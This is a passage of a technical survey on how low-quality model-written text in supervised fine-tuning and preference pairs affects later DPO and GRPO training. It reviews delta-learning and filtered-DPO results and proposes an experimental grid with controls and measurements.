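An average score doesn't show how a student's successes are spread across problems. Suppose one student solves each problem in 30% of its attempts, while another always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the rest. The second scores higher, 40% against 30%, but GRPO can't improve it. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same problem, and the second student's answers to any problem are either all right or all wrong. With groups of eight, the first student has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer to each problem,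 and reinforcement learning can make such answers more common.

This agrees with the odds formula, in which preference training and reinforcement learning both multiply the odds of answers that the student can already give. If the probability of a good answer is zero, multiplying its odds leaves it at zero. Later training therefore depends on the fine-tuned student's chance of giving a good answer to each kind of prompt, which an average over prompts measures poorly.

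Kang and colleagues therefore recommend predicting final scores from two other measures. One is the share of problems that the student solves at least once in a large number of attempts. The other is the loss on held-out examples, which rises sharply when a student has trained too long on the same data. These measures improved the predictions considerably, in the best cases raising the explained share of the variation in final scores by 50 percentage points.

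The second recommendation is consistent with the earlier finding that weak text may not show up in validation loss. Overtraining makes the student too confident in its memorised solutions, which raises the loss on new ones, whereas a minority of weak answers in the training mixture barely affects that loss. A rising validation loss is therefore a reason to distrust a fine-tuned model, but a low one doesn't show that its answers are good.

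In the code experiment, DPO kept improving with more SFT, but GRPO's score was 9.1% lower, in relative terms, after five epochs of SFT than after three. The share of code pairs that the student got right at least once in eight attempts also fell sharply. Li, Yu and Wang conclude that too much SFT prevents the student from trying different lines of reasoning. But GRPO did much worse with no SFT than with any amount of it. GRPO may respond differently from DPO because it needs varied answers throughout training, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of answers sampled once.

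Researchers disagree about how SFT affects later reinforcement learning. In the work Kang and colleagues cite, DeepSeek calls an initial SFT stage necessary in its R1 report, Meta warns in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT can constrain reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues find that reinforcement learning works better without SFT. Kang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cen and colleagues in which SFT on specially written "exploratory" examples lowered the score after SFT but improved the final score.

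This does not support fine-tuning on GPT-2's answers. Exploratory examples lower the immediate score because they show the student various ways to approach a problem, some of which later succeed. GPT-2's answers to open-ended questions also add some variety, but very little of it leads to a good answer. They could help in the same way only if they raised the student's chance of giving at least one good answer in many attempts.

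Misra and colleagues found that repair was possible after SFT on corrupted solutions, and this finding is more relevant to weak text. The two code recipes that scored below the untrained model with one attempt scored slightly above it with eight (25.99 and 23.25, compared with 22.23). These students could still find correct answers, and their main problem was that they gave them too rarely. Reinforcement learning with a reliable reward might have recovered much of the loss, but most requests to an assistant have no answer key on which to base such a reward.

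## Using weak-model text in preference pairs

SFT trains the student to imitate the answers it is given, so answers worse than the student's own usually harm it. A preference pair instead trains the student on a comparison between two answers. Suppose a student writes decent cover letters, and a pair contains two poor ones, only the better of which mentions the job. Imitating the better letter would make the student's writing worse, but learning to prefer it to the other could still help if the student's own letters say too little about the job.

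Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference pairs can improve a student model even if it already writes better than either answer in the pair. "Delta" is their word for the quality gap between the two answers.

### The same weak answers in SFT and in DPO

Geng and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models. They removed answers from models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The highest-rated model left was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. They then trained each of two Llama 3 students, rated 1103 and 1176, either by SFT on the chosen answers or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives the average score across eight benchmarks.

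| Student | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

For the larger student, SFT lowered the IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it to 81.1. DPO's average gain of 0.6 points is small, but the 8.4-point difference between DPO and SFT on the same weak answers is much harder to dismiss. However, the supervision wasn't entirely weak, because GPT-4's scores determined which answer in each pair was preferred.

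Another experiment used no strong judge. The student, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, answered 50,000 prompts by greedy decoding. These were the chosen answers, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama wrote the rejected ones. The student therefore never saw a chosen answer better than what it already wrote. DPO raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 63.2, so it mattered which model's answers were preferred. The differences are small, but all are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

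### Eighty-one bold headings

Geng and colleagues also ran a test that measured quality by the number of bold section headings in an answer. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with exactly two, three or nine headings and used 16,384 examples to train the same model. The table shows the average number of headings it then wrote when a new prompt asked for bold sections.

| Training | Headings per answer |
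|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the number of headings in the student's answers towards three, but preference training that favored the same answers over two-heading ones raised it far above anything in the training data. By the test's own measure, delta learning succeeded by a wide margin.

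The answers were close to unreadable. In one example, the student went from 5 headings to 89 by putting almost every word in bold. Pairs of this kind give the student a direction to move in but no stopping point. The same could happen with any other consistent difference between the answers in a set of pairs, such as length or politeness, and a developer who measures only the intended trait would see the score go up. SFT on nine headings also overshot its target, but by far less than DPO did.

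### Replacing strong generators with small ones

In the largest experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference pairs in Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. In the original recipe, strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write the answers, and GPT-4o scores them at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the fine-tuned student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Instead of having a judge compare answers, they used one small model to write all the chosen answers and the next-smaller model in the same family to write all the rejected ones.

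The table shows results for the student after DPO. The averages cover 11 benchmarks, and MATH is a test of competition mathematics.

| Preference pairs | Average of chosen generator | Student's average | AlpacaEval | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 | 39.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 | 40.9 | 75.0 |
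| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 | 42.6 | 78.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several strong models | 63.0 | 32.8 | 42.6 | 80.4 |

The best small-model pairs worked as well as the original pairs. Their 0.4-point lead means little because both teams picked the best of several random seeds. The recipe also worked on a different student model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its score from 50.0 to 55.0. Training that model on its original preference data gave 54.8.

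Calling Qwen 2.5 3B "weak" needs some qualification, because its average was about the same as the student's and it scored higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including MATH (63.1 against 31.2). Some of the student's gain may have come from learning to imitate better answers. But that can't explain the gain on IFEval, where the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen scored only 64.0.

The pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen are a stricter test, because that model's average was 11.4 points below the student's. Training on them raised the student's average by 2.1 points. Much of this gain came from MATH, where the small Qwen was ahead of the student, and the average gain on the other ten benchmarks was about 1.35 points. But the student also improved on school mathematics, from 76.0 to 79.8, although the Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 66.2.

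The larger model was not always the safer one. Training on the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B lowered the student's average on six safety benchmarks from 93.2 to 85.5, while training on the original pairs lowered it to 87.3. The largest losses were in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Qwen 3B scored lower than Qwen 1.5B on those tests (57.6 against 71.1), and Geng and colleagues suggest that the pairs therefore favoured the less resistant model. When one generator is better on average but worse on an important trait, DPO may teach the student both differences.

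### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by making 21 preference sets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen answers. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's score after DPO rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pairs followed the same pattern.

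SFT on a Qwen model's answers helped only when that model was stronger than the student, and stronger models helped more. DPO helped even when a weaker model wrote the chosen answers, although chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than the quality gap between them and the rejected answers would predict. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as the student, using a stronger one added little. The best DPO set with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. However, the student had already been through SFT on strong data, which may have left less for further SFT to improve.

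A positive gap is not enough by itself to improve the student, since two sets made it worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen wrote the chosen answers, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers both fell, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suspect that this displacement is most harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

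### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. The student is a classifier that outputs yes or no depending on the sign of a weighted sum of random inputs. Its weights form a $d$-dimensional vector, and $\theta^*$ is the vector of correct weights. The classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between these two vectors. Accuracy is 100% at 0° and 50%, or chance, at 90°.

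Two teachers label every input, and the better one supplies the chosen label. Training makes the chosen label more likely and the rejected one less likely. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the vectors of the better and the worse teacher. The better teacher is closer to $\theta^*$, so $v$ points partly towards $\theta^*$ even if both teachers are poor. But $v$ also contains some of the teachers' errors, and these could reinforce the student's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. The student starts to improve if

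$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's vector, scaled to length 1, perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of $v$. Both parts represent errors. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing mistakes.

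In a high-dimensional space, two unrelated error vectors are almost at right angles, so the right side is close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

A small overlap in errors is enough to break the condition. In the same example, if the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the student stops benefiting once the correlation between its errors and the better teacher's exceeds about 0.25. A model that makes the same mistakes as the student can therefore be a bad source of chosen responses, even if it is clearly better than the model that generates the rejected ones.

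Training also has to stop early enough, because it moves the student's weights in a straight line along $v$, and if they move far enough, their starting values no longer matter. The table shows calculated results for the same three accuracies, assuming that the student's errors are unrelated to the teachers'.

| Errors of the two teachers | Student's best accuracy | Accuracy after unlimited training |
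|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other | 80.2% | 57.0% |
| In the same direction | 87.4% | 85.0% |

When the teachers are unrelated, the gain is tiny, and a student that trains for too long ends up worse than both teachers. When the teachers err in the same direction, subtracting one from the other removes most of the errors and leaves mainly the useful part. This may be one reason pairing two models from the same family worked so well, but a language model is far more complicated than this classifier, and nobody has tested the explanation.

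### When the chosen answers dominate

In apparent contrast, Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines what DPO achieves, and that the rejected answers matter much less. They used the same student model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the average gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers, the AlpacaEval score, and the mean of the other four benchmarks, which test knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness.

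| Chosen / rejected | Gap in reward | AlpacaEval | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best / worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best / low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High / worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium / worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low / worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

Pan and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores depended more on the chosen answers than on the rejected ones. Changing the rejected answers moved the score by less than 3 points when the best answers were the chosen ones, while changing the chosen answers moved it by more than 10 when the worst answers were the rejected ones. Changing the chosen answers also changes the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers, but another experiment separated the two effects. Raising the average reward of the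 chosen answers from −5.2 to −3.0, with the gap kept near 3.5, raised AlpacaEval from 24.3 to 33.0. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 with the same chosen answers raised it only from 31.6 to 33.0.

The other four benchmarks support the conclusion less clearly. On these, pairing "high" answers with the worst ones worked better than pairing the best answers with any of the three middle groups. The rejected answers, or the quality gap within each pair, therefore mattered about as much there as the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues' claim holds mainly for AlpacaEval, where style strongly affects scores.

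They also proved that DPO becomes nearly the same as SFT on the chosen answers if the student keeps generating the rejected ones as it trains. The push away from the rejected answers roughly cancels when averaged over the student's own answers, leaving only the pull towards the chosen answers and a β penalty. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, and SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8. The theorem implies that if the chosen answers are weak, DPO would make the student worse, as SFT does. The swapped pairs in Geng and colleagues' experiment are an example, since they ranked a weaker model's answers above the student's own and lowered its average score.

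### Measuring quality relative to the student

Comparing the chosen answers with the student's own resolves some of the disagreement. Both groups found that pairs of poor answers can help. The student's AlpacaEval score doubled when Pan and colleagues used "low" answers as the chosen ones and the worst answers as the rejected ones. Both groups also found that improving the chosen answers helps when they are weak, and that widening the quality gap within a pair helps little once it is large enough.

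The two papers' results still differ when the chosen answers are better than the student's. Improving the chosen answers beyond the student's level made little difference to Geng and colleagues' averages, but in Pan and colleagues' results, the AlpacaEval score was 5.6 points higher with the best answers than with the "high" ones. The best answers were clearly above the student's level on this benchmark, because SFT on them almost tripled the student's score. Pan and colleagues don't give the reward of the student's own answers, so we can't tell which of the lower groups fell below that level. The choice of benchmark may also explain some of the difference, since Geng and colleagues averaged AlpacaEval with ten others.

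Neither account explains all the results. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen wrote the best chosen answers in the experiment, yet two of the sets that used them still harmed the student. Pan and colleagues also found a limit to delta learning when they trained on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset. The chosen answers were rated "low" and the rejected ones were the worst available, with an average gap of only 1.0. The student's IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.5, and its mean over all five benchmarks fell by about a point. Combining weak chosen answers with a narrow gap is probably harmful.

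### Whether a small β explains the extrapolation

In Pan and colleagues' formula for the model that DPO approaches, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies is raised to the power $1/\beta$. A power above 1 exaggerates the difference between chosen and rejected answers, which might explain how a student can surpass the chosen ones.

A strong student can improve without this exaggeration. Suppose the rejected generator gives good answers 40% of the time, the chosen generator 60% and the student 80%. The odds of a good answer are 2.25 times as high for the chosen generator as for the rejected one. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the student's own odds by 2.25, from 4 to 9, which raises its share of good answers from 80% to 90%. The student improves even though the chosen answers are worse on average than its own, because the formula scales the student's existing odds instead of replacing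 them with the chosen generator's.

The exponent matters more if the student starts at the level of the rejected answers. A student at 40% would reach exactly 60% with β at 1 and would need a smaller β to go further. With β at 0.5, it would reach 77%.

The exponent is well above 1 in both papers. Pan and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives an exponent of 10. Geng and colleagues used a β of 5 or 10, but their loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length. For two answers of 700 tokens each, this is equivalent to a β of about 0.007 or 0.014 in the ordinary loss. At those values, the formula predicts much larger changes than real training produces. Neither paper compares students trained with clearly different exponents, so the effect of β on extrapolation remains untested.

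The bold-heading result needs another explanation in any case, because the formula gives no prediction for it. Every chosen answer had three headings and every rejected one had two, so an answer with 81 headings was in neither set and its ratio is zero divided by zero. The student must have represented the number of headings as something it could increase, much as the student in the earlier example about Australia's capital increased its hedging.

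### Filtering out pairs with weak chosen answers

Before these experiments, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) had examined preference sets of uneven quality. The students were Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, much closer in size to GPT-2 than the Llama and Tülu models are. For the two smaller models, the fine-tuned student wrote all the answers and a separate reward model ranked them.

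In the low-quality set, the chosen answer was the better of two samples. In the high-quality set, it was the best of 16 samples, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other 15. A mixed set took half of its prompts from each. The 160-million-parameter student reached a lower reward when trained with DPO on the mixed set than on the high-quality set. RLHF, with a reward model trained on the same pairs, did about equally well with both sets.

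A likely reason is that DPO treats a poor chosen answer as something like a target, whereas RLHF uses it only to train the reward model. Morimura and colleagues add that low-quality chosen answers do more damage than good rejected answers. If one good answer becomes less likely, the student still has many others, but making a bad answer more likely takes probability away from other answers.

Their remedy uses a reward model as a filter. Before each pass through the data, the student answers every prompt, and the reward model scores its answer against the chosen one. If the student's answer scores higher, the filter permanently removes the pair, so the chosen answers have to meet a higher standard as the student improves. With this filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter student performed as well after training on the mixed set as it did after ordinary DPO on the high-quality set.

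The largest student was trained with either DPO or filtered DPO on conversations from Anthropic. The original dataset supplied 25% of the answers, and the student generated the rest. GPT-4o compared each version with the fine-tuned model before preference training. On helpfulness prompts, it chose the DPO student 54.3% of the time and the filtered-DPO student 62.8%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 89.1% and 94.4%.

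This rule would discard most of the pairs that delta learning depends on, since their chosen answers are worse than the student's. Yet the pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen improved the student trained on them. The two findings are compatible because Morimura and colleagues compared weak pairs with better pairs, while Geng and colleagues compared them with no preference training. A weak pair can be better than none and still hold back a student that has better pairs to learn from. The gap between chosen and rejected answers also differs, because two random samples from one model are often about equally good. The later experiments therefore support the emphasis on chosen answers, but they don't support discarding every pair whose chosen answer is worse than the student's own.

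### Deciding which weak answer is better

Delta learning needs a way to tell which of two answers is better. Geng and colleagues used model size, treating the larger model's answer as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. The difference came largely from AlpacaEval, which penalises length, and the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers.

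Preference training can help even when both answers in a pair are wrong. In *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), cited by Geng and colleagues, Yao and colleagues trained models on pairs of incorrect answers, with the less incorrect one as the chosen answer. This improved results on tasks such as knowledge puzzles and writing biographies. The best labelling method they compared used GPT-4 as the judge, so it relied on a strong model to assess weak text.

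Small models can also judge the text in preference pairs. Morimura and colleagues filtered pairs with reward models of 14, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the 160-million-parameter student, the two smaller reward models gave better results than the largest. A 160-million-parameter reward model was also good enough to filter pairs for the 1.4-billion-parameter student. These reward models were trained on a larger model's rankings, so the filtering relied mainly on that model's judgement.

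In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues studied the broader question of whether supervision from a weaker model can bring out a strong pretrained model's abilities. A later method, *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), compares a small model's probabilities before and after preference training and applies the difference to a larger model. It doesn't use the small model's answers as targets or its judgments as labels. Geng and colleagues describe it as using a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly the size of the largest GPT-2, to align one with about 7 billion.

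### GPT-2 on the rejected side

None of these experiments used GPT-2 to write answers, so we can only infer its value in preference pairs. Its text seems safer as the rejected answer than as the chosen one. If a competent model writes the chosen answers, the gap between the two will be far larger than the one at which gains levelled off. Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that very bad rejected answers do no harm, since pairing the best answers with the worst worked at least as well as pairing them with better rejected answers.

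Such pairs may be too easy. A student can separate a helpful answer from a second writing assignment without learning what makes an answer good. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token GPT-2 answer by 50 relative to the reference model, or 0.25 per token, and leaves that of the chosen answer unchanged. With β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the DPO update falls from 50% to 0.7% of its maximum, so the pair has little effect on further training.

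The student could also learn mainly to avoid length and repetition. Even in Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for the chosen ones, apparently because the model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit. GPT-2 does the same under greedy decoding. A student trained on such pairs might learn to write shorter answers, whether or not they are better.

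GPT-2's text would be more useful as rejected answers if the student had learned GPT-2's faults in SFT. The pairs would then target a fault the student has, such as answering a request with another request. For a student without that fault, a developer would probably do better with rejected answers from a stronger model, or with a mixture of easy and difficult pairs.

### GPT-2 on the chosen side

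Applying the delta-learning recipe directly to GPT-2 would mean using the largest model's answers as the chosen responses and the smallest model's as the rejected ones. The largest model does write more credible text and answer more factual questions correctly. But the weakest model that Geng and colleagues used to generate chosen responses was instruction-trained and solved two thirds of the school mathematics problems, and its pairs already produced a smaller gain than their quality gap predicted.

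For open-ended questions, most GPT-2 pairs would contain two bad answers. Suppose the largest GPT-2 gives a good answer 5% of the time and the smallest 1%. Then both answers are bad in about 94% of pairs. When exactly one answer is good, it is the chosen one about five times in six, but such pairs are rare. More often, the two answers would differ in fluency or repetition, where a current student model has little left to learn. Because most pairs would contain two similarly poor answers, the set could resemble the combination that Pan and colleagues found harmful, in which the chosen answers are weak and only slightly better than the rejected ones.

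Ranking GPT-2's answers above the student's own would almost certainly be a mistake. The pairs would train the student to prefer worse answers, and Pan and colleagues' theorem implies that the result would approach SFT on GPT-2's text. If a developer has only GPT-2 text and reliable labels, training a reward model on the pairs may be safer than DPO, because the student never learns directly from the weak answers. However, the reward model would have to score answers that are much better than any in its training data. Morimura and colleagues' result doesn't show that it could, because their pairs came from the student itself.

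## Designing a test of the whole sequence

Nobody seems to have tested whether GPT-2 text in SFT still affects a model after preference training. Five literature searches found no published study that varies the share of that text in SFT and then applies preference training. Researchers have run parts of this experiment, and their results can help in designing the whole.

### The closest published experiments

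After fine-tuning students on sets of corrupted solutions, Misra and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning. These students then scored at most 1.83 points below the student that started from clean solutions. They also fine-tuned a student on eight three-line examples of wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, that student solved 69.3% of the test problems, compared with 60.7% for the student that started from clean solutions and 35.0% for one with no SFT.

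Misra and colleagues conclude that a model mainly learns the form of an answer from SFT, then finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. GPT-2's answers often lack the right form too, so models trained on them may not recover in the same way. Chance may also explain part of the result. Training on eight correct sums led to a final score of only 60.9%, and wrong arithmetic is unlikely to raise the score by eight points.

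Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used a grid similar to the one needed here but varied opinions instead of quality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers, raising the share that matched the Democratic majority from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They then trained each of the 11 models further on each of the same 11 mixtures. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to the opinions they had after SFT, and reversing an extreme opinion took a clear majority of opposing examples. In a quality preference set, the chosen answer is always the better one, so the set resembles their lopsided mixtures more than the balanced mixture.

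Djuhera and colleagues applied DPO to Llama models fine-tuned on Tülu, SmolTalk and TuluTalk, and the models fine-tuned on TuluTalk still performed best. These mixtures all consist mostly of good text, and Djuhera and colleagues did not vary the share of low-quality text. Feng and Yang did not vary it in their GPT-2 experiments either.

### The grid

The student should be a pretrained model without instruction training, so that SFT is its only source of assistant behaviour. The researcher collects 10,000 prompts, each with one good answer from a strong model and several answers from the largest GPT-2. The share $p$ of low-quality answers is 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80%.

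In the replacement arm, each prompt has one answer, and GPT-2's answer replaces the good one for a fraction $p$ of the prompts, chosen at random. Otherwise, the student could learn to associate the weak style with one kind of prompt. In the addition arm, every prompt keeps its good answer, and GPT-2's answers to the same prompt are added. For GPT-2 to supply 80% of the answers, each prompt needs four from GPT-2.

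Every run trains on the same number of answer tokens, equal to five passes over 10,000 examples. The table shows how the two arms reach that total.

| Low-quality share | Replacement: good + GPT-2 | Passes | Addition: good + GPT-2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 + 0 | 5 | 10,000 + 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 9,000 + 1,000 | 5 | 10,000 + 1,111 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 8,000 + 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 + 2,500 | 4 |
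| 40% | 6,000 + 4,000 | 5 | 10,000 + 6,667 | 3 |
| 80% | 2,000 + 8,000 | 5 | 10,000 + 40,000 | 1 |

At a given $p$, students in both arms train on good answers equally often. When $p$ is 80%, for example, one student trains on 2,000 good answers five times each and the other on 10,000 once each. The arms differ only in the number of distinct examples, so training length can't explain a difference in their results.

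Differences in answer length can also change GPT-2's share of the training data. If GPT-2's answers averaged 400 tokens and the good ones averaged 200, a dataset with 20% GPT-2 examples would get 33% of its tokens from GPT-2. The researcher can avoid this by sampling several GPT-2 answers per prompt and using those closest in length to the good answer.

### Fixed pairs and self-generated pairs

In the first version of the preference stage, all nine fine-tuned models train with DPO on one fixed set of pairs written by other models, with the same β, learning rate and number of steps. Weak SFT text can then affect the final model only through the starting weights and the reference model.

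In the second version, each fine-tuned model writes its own pairs by answering every preference prompt twice, and the same judge picks the better answer in each pair. The weak text can therefore affect the final model through these pairs as well as through fine-tuning.

Comparing the two versions directly would be misleading, because self-generated pairs may work better or worse even when the SFT data is clean. The researcher should subtract that difference. Let $F(p)$ be the final share of bad answers with fixed pairs and $S(p)$ the share with self-generated ones. The effect of weak SFT text through the pairs is

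$$[S(p)-S(0)]-[F(p)-F(0)]$$

Suppose that raising $p$ from 0 to 40% raises the final bad share from 2 to 10% with fixed pairs, and from 1 to 6% with self-generated pairs. The difference between the two increases is $5-8=-3$ percentage points, so the self-generated pairs removed some of the damage.

The effect could be positive or negative. A model's own pairs show its actual faults, which should help. But at $p=80\%$, many pairs may contain two bad answers. The researcher should therefore grade a sample of each model's pairs and record how many contain one good and one bad answer.

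### Controls

One control applies preference training without SFT. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) tried this with OPT-350M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Medium. Before any fine-tuning, some of the model's answers were irrelevant, incomplete or empty, and DPO alone did not beat SFT. A pretrained model may fail like this only because it doesn't know the expected format. A companion run should therefore start with SFT on eight short examples that show the format and little else, as in the experiment with wrong sums.

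The next control is SFT on only the good answers, such as the 2,000 that remain at 80% replacement, again for five passes. It separates the harm done by GPT-2's answers from the harm done by having fewer good ones.

The last control replaces preference training with more SFT, on the chosen answers from the fixed pairs. Pan and colleagues similarly compared DPO with continued SFT. Longer SFT could well repair more than DPO. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all 11 models back to equal agreement with both parties, whatever their starting opinion, while DPO did not.

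### What to measure before and after preference training

All the models answer the same new prompts before and after preference training. Some of these prompts should be worded differently from the training prompts. When Liu and colleagues changed the answer labels from numbers to letters, the effect they were measuring shrank by up to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

- Bad sampled answers: the share that people or a judge grade as bad, with one answer per prompt at temperature 1. Validation loss can't replace this measure, because it barely reacts to a minority of weak answers.
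- Win rate: how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed set of answers from one finished $p=0$ model.
- Correctness: accuracy on questions with an answer key, in one attempt and in the best of many.
- Diversity: Self-BLEU among several answers to the same prompt.
- Distance from the reference model: the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers sampled from the student.
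- Likelihood of the chosen and rejected answers: the log-probability of each, recorded separately on held-out pairs.

The share of bad answers after SFT may differ from $p$. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data on the questions that data covered. If answer quality behaves the same way, training on 20% GPT-2 text would produce fewer than 20% bad answers, and training on 80% would produce more than 80%.

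The researcher should compare the odds of a bad answer as well as the percentages. If training on the fixed pairs divides the odds by the same number at every $p$, it works equally well on all the models, and the remaining differences come from their odds before preference training.

Each model's distance is measured from its own reference, so two models can each move 10 nats and still end up far apart. To show whether the models converge, the test should also measure every model's distance from one $p=0$ fine-tuned model, before and after preference training.

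No single measurement detects every failure. The table pairs common failures with their signs.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Weak habits survive preference training | The bad share falls but stays above that of the $p=0$ model |
| Preference training hardly changed the model | Distance from the reference is near zero, and the gap between chosen and rejected likelihoods barely grows |
| Likelihood displacement | Chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, and the bad share may rise |
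| The student learned to write longer answers, not better ones | Win rate and length rise, but correctness and the length-controlled win rate do not |
| Answers became too uniform | Self-BLEU rises, and the best-of-many score falls even if the one-attempt score rises |
| SFT damaged the student's knowledge | Correctness is low even in the best of many attempts, although the answers are fluent and on topic |
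| SFT went on too long | Loss on held-out good answers rises while the score after SFT still improves |
| The student knows the answer but ignores the format | Correctness is low under strict scoring and recovers when the question restricts the form of the answer |
| Self-generated pairs were too poor | Few pairs contain a good answer, and the bad share falls less than with fixed pairs |

The format failure is easy to mistake for lost knowledge. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, and all 12 models they compared appeared to lose about 3 points on common-sense questions. When they asked for a more constrained answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

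Measurements taken after SFT can't replace those taken after preference training. Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores at the two stages, perhaps because scores varied so little after reinforcement learning. The earlier measurements can still save compute. Kang and colleagues suggest dropping a fine-tuned model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another. That advice suits a developer choosing a recipe, but a researcher who followed it here would remove the weak arms from the experiment.

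### Checking the judge

Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and DPO often makes answers longer. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore reports a length-controlled win rate next to the ordinary one. A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, so the test should present each pair in both orders. The judge should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the good answers, in case it favours its own family's style. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) repeats its DPO comparisons with more than one judge.

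Some scoring errors come from the software used with the judge. In the Greek experiment, a bug put a stray marker before otherwise correct answers from one model, and the judge failed them for it. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fixed the bug, an apparent loss in grammar became a gain.

A null test can catch such faults. The judge compares two sets of answers from the same model, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), and any difference beyond the expected noise indicates a problem with the measurement. That noise can be large. According to *evalci* (2026), two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

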